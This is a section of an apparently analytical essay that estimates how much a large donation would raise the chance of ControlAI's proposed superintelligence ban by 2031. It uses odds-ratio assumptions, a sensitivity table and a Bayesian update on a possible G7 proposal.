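6. Which results in the next two years would change my mind?

For ControlAI, the event is that either of its two kinds of ban is in force by the end of 2031 and before anyone has built superintelligence. Trump has rejected global rules, and the United States and China have no binding limit between them, so 2% is a reasonable guess for the chance of a ban without the extra money, though 0.5% and 5% are also defensible.

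For ControlAI's 10% to be right, the money would then have to multiply the odds by about 5.4. The evidence from American lobbying suggested a factor of about 1.1 for one capable group and 2.3 for a much better-resourced side. Since $50 million a year is a lot for one group, 1.5 is a fair starting point. Suppose finally that there is a 15% chance the campaign backfires and divides the odds by the same factor. The marginal impact is then about 0.7 percentage points. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

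| Assumption | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban without the money | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 0.19 to 1.7 points |
| Factor by which the campaign changes the odds | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.14 to 6.6 points |
| Chance of backfire | 40% | 15% | 5% | 0.32 to 0.89 points |

The answer depends far more on the factor than on anything else. The fourth question is a reason to be wary of the upper end of the factor's range, because a campaign that thought its own influence was modest would not have attracted so much discussion. If the donor gives a 5% chance to the factor of 5.4 and otherwise assumes 1.1, the expected impact is about 0.46 points, and over two thirds of it comes from the higher factor. If she gives the higher factor only a 1% chance, the expected impact is about 0.2 points.

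She can get evidence about which case she is in before any treaty is signed. Suppose that within two years of ControlAI getting the money, there is a 40% chance that a G7 government formally proposes a ban if the campaign is as powerful as ControlAI hopes, and a 5% chance if it isn't. A proposal in that time would raise her confidence in the higher factor from 5% to about 30%, and her estimate of the impact from 0.46 to about 2 points. Without one, her estimate would fall to about 0.35 points.
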